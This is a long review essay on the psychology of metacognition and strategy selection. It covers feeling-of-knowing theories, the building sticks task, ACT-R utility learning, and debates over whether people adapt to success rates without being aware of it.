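Koriat (1993) proposed instead, in his *accessibility* account, that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind when people search for an answer, and how easily. They might recall a first letter, a related name or something about the meaning. Wrong fragments strengthen the feeling as much as right ones, because people cannot tell which are which.

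*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes an experiment in which people tried to recall strings of letters. The more letters they produced, correct or not, the more confident they were that they would recognise the whole string later. The number of letters they produced predicted their later success about as well as their own judgements did. These judgements are usually of some use because most of what people recall is correct.

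The feeling of knowing is misleading when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None of them knew, but 42% named a state. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but the true figure was 8%. The College of William and Mary brought no states to mind and produced no feeling of knowing.

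Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity and accessibility work as a cascade, with the familiarity of the question acting first. If it is high enough, the person searches her memory, and whatever she finds then raises or lowers her feeling of knowing the answer. To test this, they wrote questions in sets of four. One set covered the composer and the choreographer of two ballets, the well-known *Swan Lake* and the obscure *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind.

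When participants judged their knowledge after trying to recall the answer, the results broadly fitted the proposal. Familiar ballets and larger categories both raised the feeling of knowing, and category size mattered much more when the ballet was familiar. The results fitted the prediction about timing less well. If familiarity acts first, category size should have little effect on very fast judgements, but participants who had to respond as soon as they had read the question still said yes to 47.6% of the questions with large categories and 34.6% of those with small ones. When the researchers, at Reder's suggestion, pressed people to respond even faster, the average response time fell to 1.7 seconds and the difference shrank to 55.4% against 47.6%.

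To account for this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggested that some fragments come to mind automatically while a person reads, before any deliberate search. This is plausible, but it makes accessibility much harder to distinguish from familiarity, since a familiar question will nearly always bring more associations to mind than an unfamiliar one. The 1.7 seconds, which includes reading time and is twice Reder and Ritter's deadline, may also have been long enough for a short search.

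Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tried to raise the familiarity of the question and the strength of the answer separately. Showing people the cue words beforehand raised their feeling of knowing but not their recall, while strengthening the answers raised recall but not the feeling. In another experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, showing people the answers beforehand also raised the feeling of knowing.

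Spehn and Reder accept that both sources exist but object to familiarity's role in the cascade. They argue that the early signal itself controls thought, because it determines whether a person tries to retrieve the answer at all. In the cascade, it only starts a search, and the results of that search produce the feeling that matters. They also argue that the special problems are evidence against accessibility. People had little chance to learn the answers to these problems, so on Koriat's account they should have chosen "retrieve" less often than for ordinary problems.

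This is a good argument against using accessibility to explain the first 850 milliseconds, but in Koriat's cascade familiarity dominates at that stage, as Schunn and colleagues found. The arithmetic results therefore fit both positions. The remaining dispute is mainly about how important the early signal is compared with what follows, and whether people feel it.

### Does the early signal reach awareness?

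Spehn and Reder believe that the early signal usually goes unnoticed. They suggest that people become aware of it when it stays strong while the search keeps failing, as in a tip-of-the-tongue state. The arithmetic experiments are poorly suited to testing this, because participants had to report the signal on every trial. Pressing "retrieve" is a fairly accurate report that the answer seems to be in memory, so participants could evidently report the result of the early judgement when asked.

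Participants may have been unaware of where their sense of knowing an answer came from. Someone who chooses "retrieve" for 17 # 13 is presumably recognising the numbers and mistaking this for knowing the answer. At the end of their second experiment, Schunn and colleagues asked participants whether they had used any special strategies in deciding. The participants often described idiosyncratic patterns, and ten of the 25 had also noticed the switched operators. Those ten chose "retrieve" for 30% of the switched problems from the previous day, and the others for 28%. If the ten noticed early enough to be on their guard, this did not help them, perhaps because they had to choose before they could check the operator.

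Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, looked for the signal in electrical recordings from the scalp while people did a version of the same task. They compared trials in which participants correctly retrieved the answer with trials in which they chose to calculate, using only problems participants had seen 11 to 20 times. The recordings differed within about 200 milliseconds of the problem appearing. The recordings also changed as problems became more familiar, except in the nine people who never retrieved a correct answer in time.

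It is less clear what this early difference reflects. On problems that participants had seen a moderate number of times, failed attempts at retrieval did not differ in this way from decisions to calculate. If familiarity were misleading people into choosing "retrieve", one would expect the difference to appear on those trials too, but the comparison used only about five failed retrievals per person and could easily have missed it. Paynter and colleagues also acknowledge that the recordings predicted successful retrieval better than people's own choices did, which counts somewhat against the view that the signal carries no information about the answer.

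Paynter and colleagues infer that the signal is unconscious from how early it appears. They rely on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet suggesting that a stimulus can take several hundred milliseconds to reach awareness. They acknowledge that Libet used stimuli people could barely detect, and that stronger ones may reach awareness sooner. They did not ask participants what they had felt, though they had told them to go by their initial feeling about whether they knew the answer.

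Participants had 850 milliseconds to press a key, so even if nobody is aware of anything at 200 milliseconds, a process that began unconsciously could have produced a conscious feeling in time to guide their choice. That would fit Koriat's view, whereas Spehn and Reder would expect no feeling between that process and the choice. The key press would come at the same moment in both cases, so its timing can't show which view is right.

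## How a record of success can guide choice without being reportable

Schunn and colleagues' familiarity model explains why people treat one problem differently from the next, but it includes no record of how well each strategy has been working. Other models are built around such a record, and researchers developed several of them using a puzzle in which a person's first move shows which strategy she is trying.

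### The building sticks task

In the building sticks task, a person sees a target stick and an unlimited supply of building sticks in three lengths. She has to match the target by adding and subtracting building sticks. Suppose the target is 14 units long and the building sticks are 2, 10 and 17. She can start short, with the 10, and add to it: 10 + 2 + 2 = 14. Or she can start long, with the 17, and cut it down. Researchers call these strategies undershoot and overshoot. Cutting down fails here, because taking 2s and 10s away from 17 always leaves an odd number. (She could reach 14 by adding a second long stick, 17 − 10 + 17 − 10, but that is no longer just cutting down.)

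Participants cannot do this arithmetic because they aren't told the sticks' lengths and have to judge by eye. The 17-unit stick looks slightly more promising because it is 3 units from the target, while the 10-unit stick is 4 units away. When the two starting sticks look about equally good, a participant has little basis for choosing except how well each strategy has worked so far, which the experimenter controls.

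In *Making Heads or Tails out of Selecting Problem-Solving Strategies*, Lovett and Anderson (1995) gave 68 students 90 problems on which both strategies looked equally promising. For some students, one strategy had an 80% chance of solving a problem and the other a 20% chance. For others, the chances were 60% and 40%. The computer controlled which strategy would work by switching between nearly identical versions of each problem, with sticks that differed by a pixel or two, and no student noticed.

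In the conditions where every problem had a solution, students ended up starting with the better strategy about as often as it succeeded, which was 80% or 60% of the time. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. Students would do better to start with the better strategy every time. When its success rate is 80%, always picking it gives the right first choice on 80% of problems, whereas picking it on a random 80% of problems gives the right first choice on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

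The averages concealed large differences between students. Three students in the 80% condition chose the better strategy on at least 43 of the last 45 problems. A person who chose it with 80% probability on each problem would do that about three times in a thousand. Across all conditions, most students favoured the better strategy more strongly than matching predicts.

Lovett and Anderson's fuller 1996 paper, *History of Success and Current Context in Problem Solving*, showed that how a problem looks and how well a strategy has worked before jointly influence the first move. Some participants named strategies other than the ones they had used. A first move is compatible with several strategies, so these reports may not mean that the participants did not know what they were doing. In the example above, a person who always starts with a long stick and a person who takes whichever stick looks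 nearest will both pick up the 17. Telling them apart takes many problems, and someone who switched between the two strategies during the session could describe either one and be partly right.

### A number for each rule

Lovett and Anderson modelled these choices in ACT-R. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) describes ACT-R as a *cognitive architecture*, a general theory of how the brain achieves human thought, which also runs as software. An ACT-R model acts through if–then rules called productions. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to ACT R*, the "if" part of a rule must match the current contents of a few temporary stores called buffers. One buffer, for example, tracks the current task. The "then" part specifies an action, such as pressing a button or recalling a memory.

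In the building sticks model, starting short is one rule and starting long is another. Both match at the beginning of every problem, so the model needs a way of choosing between them. Lovett and Anderson gave each rule an estimate of its chance of success:

estimate = (α + successes) / (α + β + successes + failures)

α and β set the model's estimate of a rule's success rate before it has tried the rule. If both are 1, the estimate starts at 50% and reaches 75% after eight successes and two failures. On each problem, the model adds random noise to the estimates for both rules and uses the rule with the higher result, so it nearly always picks the rule with the higher estimate when the two are far apart and picks almost at random when they are close.

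When Lovett and Anderson grouped choices for which their model gave similar predictions, the model accounted for 99% of the variance. For individual students over the last 45 problems, it accounted for 66%, compared with 60% for simple matching. The model thus captures the general tendency very well but leaves much about individuals unexplained. Lovett and Anderson use the formula to describe changes that presumably happen in neurons, and do not think that anyone calculates it.

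Success is not the only thing that matters to someone choosing a strategy. Schunn, in *Why Motivation Only Sometimes Affects Base-Rate Sensitivity*, sets out the more general rule that ACT-R used at the time:

*U* = *PG* − *C*

*U* is the value of using a rule, *P* is its estimated chance of success, *G* is the value of reaching the goal, and *C* is the expected effort. If *G* is 20 and *C* is 3 for each strategy, a strategy that works 80% of the time has a value of 13 and one that works 20% of the time has a value of 1.

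Later versions of ACT-R replaced the separate estimates with a single running value, called the rule's *utility*, and adjust it after each reward:

new *U* = old *U* + *a* × (*R* − old *U*)

Here *R* is the reward minus the time that passed between choosing the rule and receiving the reward. The learning rate, *a*, determines how far one result moves the utility. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the building sticks model, gives its default value as 0.2. As before, the model adds noise and uses the rule with the highest result. If *S* is the utility of starting short and *L* the utility of starting long, the chance of starting short is approximately:

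e^(*S*/*t*) / [e^(*S*/*t*) + e^(*L*/*t*)]

The value of *t* depends on the amount of noise. The larger it is, the less the difference between the utilities matters.

### Ten problems after the success rate changes

Suppose that starting short has been working on 80% of problems and starting long on 20%. A solution earns 20 and a failure earns 0, so the utilities have settled at about 16 and 4. Suppose also that *t* is 8.66, which gives the model an 80% chance of starting short. Without any warning, the rates swap, and starting short now works on only two of the next ten problems. To keep the example simple, ignore delays and update only the rule that the model tries first. One possible run looks like this:

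| Problem | Chance of starting short | First choice | Result | Utility of short afterwards | Utility of long afterwards |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | Short | Fails | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 73% | Short | Fails | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 67% | Short | Works | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 72% | Short | Fails | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 66% | Long | Works | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 57% | Short | Fails | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 52% | Long | Works | 7.8 | 9.8 |
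| 8 | 44% | Long | Fails | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 50% | Short | Fails | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 45% | Long | Works | 6.2 | 10.2 |

By the eleventh problem, the chance of starting short has fallen to 39%. The preference has reversed, although nothing in the model detects a change. Each result adjusts one number, and no step compares recent problems with earlier ones.

A tally of successes and failures would adapt much more slowly than the updating rule. Someone who had started short 30 times and succeeded 24 times, then started short 10 more times and succeeded twice, would still have a 65% success rate for starting short. The updating rule gives each result less weight the older it is, which fits Reder's story experiment better.

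### Learning which strategy suits which problem

People also respond to how a problem looks, which the ten-problem example leaves out. ACT-R can account for this with extra rules. *Utility Learning* describes a model in which one rule starts with the short stick only if it is clearly closer to the target, and another starts with the short stick regardless. Each rule has its own utility, so the model can learn separately how much weight to give appearances.

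Robert Siegler and his colleagues modeled how children choose between ways of doing arithmetic. In the 1998 version, called SCADS, using a strategy strengthens its link to the type of problem at hand, and success strengthens the link most. The model also keeps an overall strength for each strategy, multiplies the two strengths, and picks the strategy with the highest product. A strategy with an overall strength of 6 but a strength of only 2 for a certain type of problem scores 12. Another with strengths of 4 and 5 scores 20, so the model uses it for that type of problem even though it is weaker overall.

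SCADS needs someone to specify the types of problem in advance. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, proposed that people instead learn to predict how each strategy will do from the features of the problem. The predicted value of a strategy is:

expected reward − (value of a unit of time × expected time taken)

Each expectation is a weighted sum of the problem's features, and experience changes the weights. With sticks, one feature might be how much closer the short stick is to the target than the long one. If this comparison proves misleading, its weight shrinks. To account for uncertainty about the weights, the model draws a set at random before each choice from those that past results make plausible, then picks the strategy that looks best under them. It therefore sometimes tries a strategy it has little data on.

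Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for short or nearly sorted lists, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists. They chose merge sort for an average of 4.9 of the six lists that suited it best. The SCADS model and models that learn only which strategy works best on average predicted that people would fail to adapt their choice to the list.

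The result is good evidence that people take a problem's features into account, but weaker evidence about how they do so. The participants had carried out both methods step by step, so they could have remembered that cocktail sort was very slow on a reversed list and reasoned from there. Lieder and Griffiths point out that explicitly weighing the pros and cons of each strategy would usually take longer than using the most accurate one, and that reasoning about how to reason could lead to an infinite regress. Those are good reasons to doubt that people deliberate before every choice, but someone choosing how to sort a long list has time for a few seconds of thought.

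### What people keep a record of

All of these models assume that the learner already has the right strategies or features to keep a record of. Marsha Lovett and Christian Schunn questioned this in 1999 with a theory called RCCL (Represent, Construct, Choose, Learn, pronounced "recycle"). People first represent the task using the features they notice. They construct strategies from those features, choose among them by success rate, and update the rates with experience. If every strategy does badly, they look for a new way to represent the task.

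According to RCCL, people learn success rates only for the strategies they have constructed. A participant who always takes the stick that looks nearest to the target will sometimes start short and sometimes start long. She may learn how often the nearest stick is the right one, but she has no strategy called "start short", so she has no record of how often starting short works and nothing to report if an experimenter asks about it afterwards. In the ACT-R explanation, by contrast, the record exists but she cannot read it.

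Schunn tested the theory by paying some participants for each problem they solved in five moves or fewer. Over 80 problems, starting long worked 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second, while the nearest stick was the right one 70% of the time throughout. Paid and unpaid participants each reduced how often they started long by 7 percentage points, although common sense suggests that people who earn money for solutions will follow the success rates more closely. Payment did make participants rely more on appearances, as RCCL predicted, because taking the nearest stick was the more successful strategy but required more effort.

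*Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance* (2025), a direct replication of one of the original RCCL experiments, recruited 144 students and analysed data from 100. Most of the others had failed an accuracy requirement on a separate memory test, and including them did not change which results were statistically significant. Participants solved 80 problems. Before and after these, they chose a first stick for ten test problems without learning whether it worked.

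The replication confirmed all four of the theory's predictions, at least in their original form. Participants began by favouring the nearest stick, learned which strategy worked more often, relied less on nearness when it was uninformative, and changed their pattern of choices most when neither nearness nor the success rates helped them. A closer analysis suggested that uninformative nearness was enough to cause these larger changes, even when one strategy worked more often than the other.

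The result for nearness also fits RCCL less well than it first seems. If people drop a useless feature from their picture of the task, it should stop affecting their choices. Yet when nearness was useless and one strategy worked more often, participants still leaned on average towards the nearest stick at the end. Their individual scores formed a single cluster, not two groups that had and had not dropped the feature. This looks more like the gradually shrinking weight in Lieder and Griffiths's model.

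Participants' descriptions of their strategies were somewhat related to what they did. Those who mentioned comparing the sticks' lengths were more likely than the others to choose the nearest one. When nearness was informative, 69% mentioned length, compared with 45% when it was not. Participants were therefore not simply inventing their accounts, although this group difference cannot show how accurate any one person was.

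### Using a number without being able to report it

Suppose someone asks the ACT-R model after the tenth problem which way of starting has worked better lately. The utilities, 6.2 for short and 10.2 for long, contain the answer, and they affect which rule the model uses next. But a rule can respond only to the contents of the buffers. ACT-R stores facts in a separate memory, and a rule can bring a fact into a buffer, where other rules can use it to produce an answer. Utilities never appear in the buffers, so no rule can use them this way.

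Even a rule that could read a utility could not recover the success rate from it. A utility of 10 could belong to a rule that immediately earns a reward of 20 on half of its tries, or to one that always earns 20 but takes ten seconds. The utility combines success and speed, and the model can choose between rules without separating the two.

The model could work through some new problems, observe that it usually starts long, and infer that starting long has probably been working, but an outsider watching its choices could make the same inference.

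ACT-R is therefore a working model in which information can guide choice without being available for report. A person's adapting to a success rate does not prove that she knew about it. The model does not have to hide or suppress the information, because it lacks the connection needed to report it, and choosing does not require that connection.

The model's success in predicting choices cannot show that people lack the connection, or that ACT-R's designers were right to leave it out. Suppose the model also had a process that copied the utilities into a buffer whenever someone asked about them. It would make the same choices on all 90 of Lovett and Anderson's problems and fit the students' choices equally well.

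When Schunn asked participants about their strategies, 10% of the unpaid group and 15% of the paid group first mentioned using what had worked before, which is close to what the ACT-R model could not report. These participants may have had some access to the record that guided their choices, or they may have remembered how a few recent problems turned out. ACT-R allows the second possibility because a model can store each result as a fact as well as use it to adjust a utility. In that case, the participants' reports would usually agree with their choices even though the two came from different records.

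## Whether the participants are really unaware

Some of the best evidence against a purely unconscious account of strategy choice comes from the group that proposed it. In 2001 Christian Schunn, Marsha Lovett and Lynne Reder published three experiments with the building sticks task, in which people start with either a short or a long stick. They changed the success rates of the two strategies partway through and afterwards asked each student about the change. This let them compare what each student had noticed with how far that student had switched strategies.

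### Students who noticed and students who did not

In the first experiment, 56 students solved 70 problems on which starting short and starting long looked equally promising. Each strategy worked on half of the first ten problems. One of them then worked on 80% of the next 30, and the other on 80% of the last 30. Schunn, Lovett and Reder measured how much each student's choices differed between the last ten problems of each 30-problem phase. A student who started short on seven of those ten problems in one phase and three in the other would score .40.

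At the end, the researchers described the two strategies and asked whether the student had noticed any pattern in which one worked, or any change in how effective they were. They counted a student as aware only if she reported a change and got its direction right. The choices of the 18 aware students shifted by .44 on average, and those of the other 37 by .17.

The .17 is unlikely to be due to chance. Given how much the scores varied, an average from 37 people has a margin of error of about .09. So students who could not report the change still adapted to it, but much less than those who could.

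*Strategy Adaptivity and Individual Differences* (Schunn and Reder, 1998) had already described this experiment. Schunn and Reder found that a simple formula, a strategy's average success rate so far, accounted for 93% of the variance in the group's averages from one block of problems to the next. Yet some students did not adapt at all, and others adapted much faster than the formula predicts. A model can therefore fit the group's average closely without describing how any particular student chose.

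### If the researchers missed some aware students

Suppose that people who are truly unaware of a change do not adapt to it at all. The 37 could still average .17 if some of them had noticed the change and the researchers failed to find out. If those students adapted as much as the 18 did, their number, *n*, would have to satisfy:

*n* × .44 / 37 = .17, so *n* ≈ 14

There would then have been 32 aware students, and the researchers would have missed 14 of them, or 44%.

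That rate is high but not absurd. The success rates changed after the 40th problem, and the questions came 30 problems later. A student could have noticed the change and forgotten it, or had a hunch that she did not think worth mentioning. But the second question was quite direct and followed a description of both strategies, so vague wording is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that students who noticed the change but didn't report it shifted as much as those who did. Students whose awareness was too faint for the two questions to detect would probably have acted on it less. If they shifted by only .22, half as much as the others, 29 of the 37 would have to have been aware. The explanation would then require almost everyone in the experiment to have noticed the change and most of them not to have reported it.

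The scores of the 37 students could help to settle this. If 14 of them had noticed the change, their scores should cluster around .44 and the others' around zero. But Schunn, Lovett and Reder's histogram combines all 56 students. In it, 20% of students shifted by more than .5, compared with the 8% expected if everyone had the same underlying tendency to adapt. A mixture of aware and unaware students would spread the scores out in this way even if the researchers had classified every student correctly. Chance alone would also blur two clusters into each other, since each score depends on only 20 choices.

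### A multiple-choice question and a second task

In the second experiment, 45 students provided data on 60 problems. Starting long worked on 70% of the first 30 problems and 30% of the last 30. This time the researchers gave the students a written multiple-choice question on whether the share of problems they could solve by starting short had risen, fallen or stayed the same by the end. They also marked whether they had noticed this in the middle of the experiment, towards the very end, or only when thinking back to answer the question.

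The third experiment used similar problems and the same questions, but its 42 students had a second task. Every three seconds they heard the letter *a* or *b*. Half pressed a key to show which letter it was, and the other half pressed a key to show whether it matched the previous letter, so they had to remember that letter.

| Student's answer | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
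| Right direction, noticed in the middle | 13 | 5 |
| Right direction, noticed late or when asked | 11 | 8 |
| Wrong direction | 10 | 9 |
| No change | 11 | 20 |

In the second experiment, students who said they had noticed in the middle shifted by .33, and those who saw no change shifted by .10. Students who gave the right answer but said they had only realised late shifted no more than those who saw no change.

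Many of the late realisations may have been guesses. Apart from the 13 who noticed in the middle, the students split 11, 10 and 11 across the three possible answers, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. Because scores varied a lot among the students who gave the wrong direction, the researchers suspected instead that some of them had noticed the change but misremembered it or marked the wrong answer. With only ten students in that group, either explanation is possible.

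The average shift was above zero in every group, and the researchers conclude that even unaware people adapt. But one of those averages, .10, comes from 11 people and has a standard error of about .06, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. Adding the 20 students in the third experiment who saw no change, whose average shift was .09, gives a combined average of about .09 with a margin of error of about .08. This is consistent with the first experiment but only just distinguishable from no adaptation.

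The misclassification explanation requires fewer mistakes in the second experiment. About three aware students among the 11 who answered "the same" would produce an average of .10. In the third experiment, students who noticed in the middle shifted by an average of .22, so about eight of the 20 would have to have been aware to explain the result. The researchers would then have missed more aware students than the five they identified, which is harder to believe. But the estimate of eight is uncertain because the .22 average comes from only five people.

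The second task seems to have affected noticing more than unreported adaptation. The share of students who noticed in the middle fell from 29% to 12%, while the shift among those who saw no change stayed almost the same. If their adaptation had depended on a conscious hunch, one might expect the distraction to have weakened it too. This is the most encouraging result for the idea of a separate unconscious process, but it comes from comparing two experiments, and the groups are too small to rule out a moderate weakening of the adaptation.

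### Working memory and reasoning

Schunn, Lovett and Reder also tested whether people keep the success rates in working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. If so, people with more working memory should adapt better, and a task that uses it up should interfere with adaptation. They found neither effect. In the first experiment, the correlation between working memory and adaptation was −.06. In the third, neither the students' capacity nor the harder letter task made a detectable difference, although students doing the harder task often said they had forgotten how they started a problem.

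These results fit ACT-R, which stores success information with the strategy itself. But they are failures to find an effect, and plausible values for the correlation in the first experiment range from −.32 to .21. They also provide little evidence about consciousness, because someone could keep in mind the single fact that starting short has been working lately with very little capacity. The researchers acknowledge that the success rates might be in working memory but take up too little of it for their tests to detect.

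*Measuring strategy adaptivity*, a study of 109 students at Mississippi State University, likewise concludes that adaptation may not rely heavily on working memory. It reports a weak positive correlation between adaptation in the building sticks task and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Reasoning ability had seemed more important in the air traffic control simulation, where people who were better at inductive reasoning tended to adapt more. Reder and Schunn counted participants as adapting only if they used the short runway less than at the start when there were few 747s, and more than at the start when there were many. Of the 43 people they could classify, 14 did both. Those 14 averaged 4,104 points per block, against 2,544 for the rest.

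Schunn and Reder (2001), in *Another source of individual differences*, developed the idea that people may have the same strategies but differ in how well they choose among them after success and failure. They had suggested that inductive reasoning helps people notice that the traffic has changed, but the building sticks results suggest the opposite. In the first experiment, students who did better on the reasoning tests were less likely to report the change in success rates (a correlation of −.33) and no more likely to adapt.

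Schunn, Lovett and Reder suggest that the better reasoners were busy looking for a cleverer method that did not exist, or were bored. Either is possible. The two sets of results rule out using reasoning ability as a measure of awareness, so a researcher who wants to know what people noticed has to ask them.

### What the correlation cannot show

Students who noticed the change adapted more, but noticing may not have caused them to adapt. A student who had drifted towards starting short might observe this about herself and infer that starting short must have been working better. Her awareness would then result from her adaptation. Or some students may have paid more attention to whether each attempt worked, which would have helped them both to adapt and to notice the change.

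The second experiment asked students when they noticed, to try to separate these possibilities. If they became aware only when looking back at the end, their awareness could not have caused earlier changes in strategy. But the students reported the time of noticing from memory too. A student who knew she had switched halfway through might conclude that she must have noticed then.

Wong, Barnes and colleagues found a similar correlation, with the same ambiguity, in *Partial awareness of strategies used in a complex decision making task*. Their participants chose objects to sort, and the researchers inferred from these choices which features of the objects each person was relying on. People claimed to use more features than their choices suggested, and the reported and inferred features only partly overlapped. Those whose reports were more accurate performed better. Knowing one's own strategy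 may improve performance, but a simple strategy applied consistently may also be easier to describe.

The obvious remedy is to control awareness directly, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of the students that the success rates have just changed. Reder found in 1988 that people can change their strategy preferences when instructed to. So conscious knowledge can produce a shift, and it probably sometimes does in the building sticks task. It is still unclear how much of the shift happens without that knowledge.

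Schunn, Lovett and Reder accepted that their results did not fit Reder and Schunn's earlier claim that implicit processes alone control strategy choice. They proposed instead that people adapt weakly when they are unaware of a change and strongly once they notice it. They also suggested that people may respond to the appearance of a problem entirely unconsciously, while their response to success rates is usually unconscious but open to conscious intervention. Their data support the claim about appearance much better than the claim that the response to success rates is usually unconscious.

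### Four requirements for a fair test

The strength of an answer such as "I didn't notice any change" as evidence of unawareness depends on the question asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of research in which psychologists had claimed that people make decisions under unconscious influence, and found little convincing evidence. They did not cover strategy choice in problem solving, but their four criteria for a good awareness test apply to it directly.

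| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty in the building sticks experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that do not affect the behaviour, such as a wish to please, should not affect the answers | A student with only a hunch may deny it to avoid being wrong |
| Relevance | The test should ask only about information that guides the behaviour | The questions were about a change, while a choice needs only the current success rate |
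| Immediacy | The test should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards | The questions came 30 problems after the change |
| Sensitivity | The test should provide good conditions for recall, such as the same cues | The questions described the strategies in general terms and did not involve solving another problem |

Relevance is the most serious difficulty. A student might think on the 65th problem, "Starting short usually works." She consciously knows the current success rate, at least roughly, and uses it. She may not know that starting short used to fail more often, because she hasn't kept track of how her opinion changed. When the researchers ask about a change, she truthfully says that she didn't notice one. They classify her as unaware, even though she was conscious of the information she used to choose.

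Newell and Shanks make a similar point about past and present causes. Someone might order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe this because her mother once said so. If she has forgotten her mother's remark, she is unaware of a cause of her choice, but the belief she acts on is conscious. Similarly, a participant may forget a run of failures but still be aware of what she learned from them. It would be better to ask participants which strategy has worked more often lately.

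The article appeared with commentaries from other researchers. The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected to presuming that a process is conscious whenever nobody has shown it to be unconscious. The philosophers Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers agreed that researchers need better tests, but thought this did not justify scepticism about unconscious processes in general. Evans's objection applies to the 37 students. If the questions put to them were poor, nobody knows how many of them were aware, and we should not presume that they were.

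The criteria can also conflict. Asking during the task reduces forgetting but may draw people's attention to something they would otherwise have missed, so Newell and Shanks require that an immediate test not influence the behaviour. Making a test more sensitive also has a drawback. If people have to choose between two answers and do better than chance, they may be using information they are not conscious of, as in blindsight. A weak test will count some aware people as unaware, and a very sensitive one may do the opposite. Newell and Shanks reply that researchers have met the criteria in practice, for example by asking several questions that converge on the same point or by asking people to bet on their decisions.

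### Small samples and hidden instructions

Even a well-designed awareness test can fail if too few people take it. Spehn and Reder cite a task called contextual cueing, in which people search for a target, such as a T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people find the target faster in these. Afterwards, they usually seem unable to tell the repeated arrangements from new ones.

Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing in 2016. Most of the awareness tests had found no significant sign of awareness, but when the reviewers pooled the results, they found that participants recognised the repeated arrangements slightly better than chance. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 16 participants would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the researchers would find no significant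 sign of awareness and might conclude that there was none.

The pooled result shows that some participants in these studies had some knowledge they could express. It doesn't show that this knowledge made them faster, because a few people could have recognised the arrangements while everyone became faster for other reasons. The building sticks experiments have a related weakness because they classify each person by one or two answers, and a single answer is a very unreliable measure of what someone knows.

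In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) used much larger samples to check a result from 2012. In the original study, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed a word and then two digits too briefly for participants to see them consciously. Participants then judged whether a visible character was a number or a letter. After a hidden "2" and "3", they recognised "5" as a number faster only when the hidden word was an instruction to add. They seemed to have unconsciously read an instruction, chosen a procedure and carried it out.

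Tal and Mudrik ran two experiments, each with 126 people and three times as many trials per person as the original. In the first, they adjusted the contrast for each participant and asked after every trial what the person had seen. The second followed the original procedure more closely. Neither experiment produced the effect, and in each the response times were about seven times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

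This is strong evidence that people cannot follow invisible instructions in this task, but much weaker evidence against unconscious adaptation to success rates. In the building sticks task, people could see every stick and knew whether each attempt had worked, but they may have missed a pattern across many problems. ACT-R's mechanism only has to raise or lower one number after each attempt, which is far less than reading a word, choosing an operation and applying it to two digits.

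Tal and Mudrik's second experiment suggests that questions at the end of a session can miss participants who saw something. As in the original study, they excluded anyone who reported having seen the hidden items or understood what the experiment was doing. The remaining 126 then took a separate test in which they had to pick the hidden word from two options. They reported seeing nothing on only 40.9% of trials, and on those trials they still chose correctly 58.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

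This may be partly because they now knew there was a word to look for. Some of the correct answers may also have come from unconscious perception. But at least some participants had probably seen more during the experiment than they said when questioned afterwards. This makes it more plausible that Schunn, Lovett and Reder missed some aware students, although it does not show that they missed as many as 14.

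### Asking after each problem

Researchers can reduce forgetting by asking people how they solved each problem right after they solve it. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, did this with second graders, aged about seven or eight. They used problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which a child can calculate step by step or answer at once by noticing that the 24s cancel out. The child's solution time and her own description gave two separate measures of whether she had used the shortcut.

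Almost 90% of the children showed the shortcut in their solution times before they reported it. They were evidently able to describe it, because most soon did. Siegler and Stern found that when children received problems that allowed the shortcut on every trial, 80% reported it within five trials of its first appearance in their solution times.

This is better evidence of unawareness than a questionnaire at the end of a session, because the children had only seconds to forget. But it concerns awareness of a strategy, not of how often the strategy has worked. The unawareness was also brief. If adults became aware of a new strategy as quickly, most would know which strategy they were using for nearly all of a 70-problem session.

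A child might also know that she used the shortcut but say that she added and then subtracted, either because her teacher solves such problems that way or because skipping the calculation feels like cheating. If she became confident enough over the next few problems to admit what she did, the delay would reflect a change in what she was willing to say. Researchers could check this by having another child describe the shortcut approvingly beforehand. If the delay came from embarrassment, it should shrink.

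Repeated questions may also change what people do. Eaves, Gilmore and Attridge (2020), in *Investigating the role of attention in the identification of associativity shortcuts*, point out that repeatedly asking someone how she solved a problem may suggest to her that there is a better way. Siegler and Stern tried to limit this effect by never asking for more than three reports in a row. Eaves and colleagues asked adults nothing until the end and used their solution times to detect when they changed strategy.

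Eaves and colleagues used problems of the form 6 + 38 − 35. Working from left to right means calculating 44 − 35, but it is easier to subtract 35 from 38 first and then add 3 to 6. They mixed problems that suited this shortcut with others that did not but were equally hard to solve from left to right. They took a person to have found the shortcut when her recent solving times on the suitable problems were at least 20% below her average on the others, three times in a row.

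Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to explain how they had solved the problems, showed them both methods and asked whether they had ever used the shortcut. In two experiments with 108 people each, 15 people in the first and 13 in the second had times that suggested they had used the shortcut but did not report using it.

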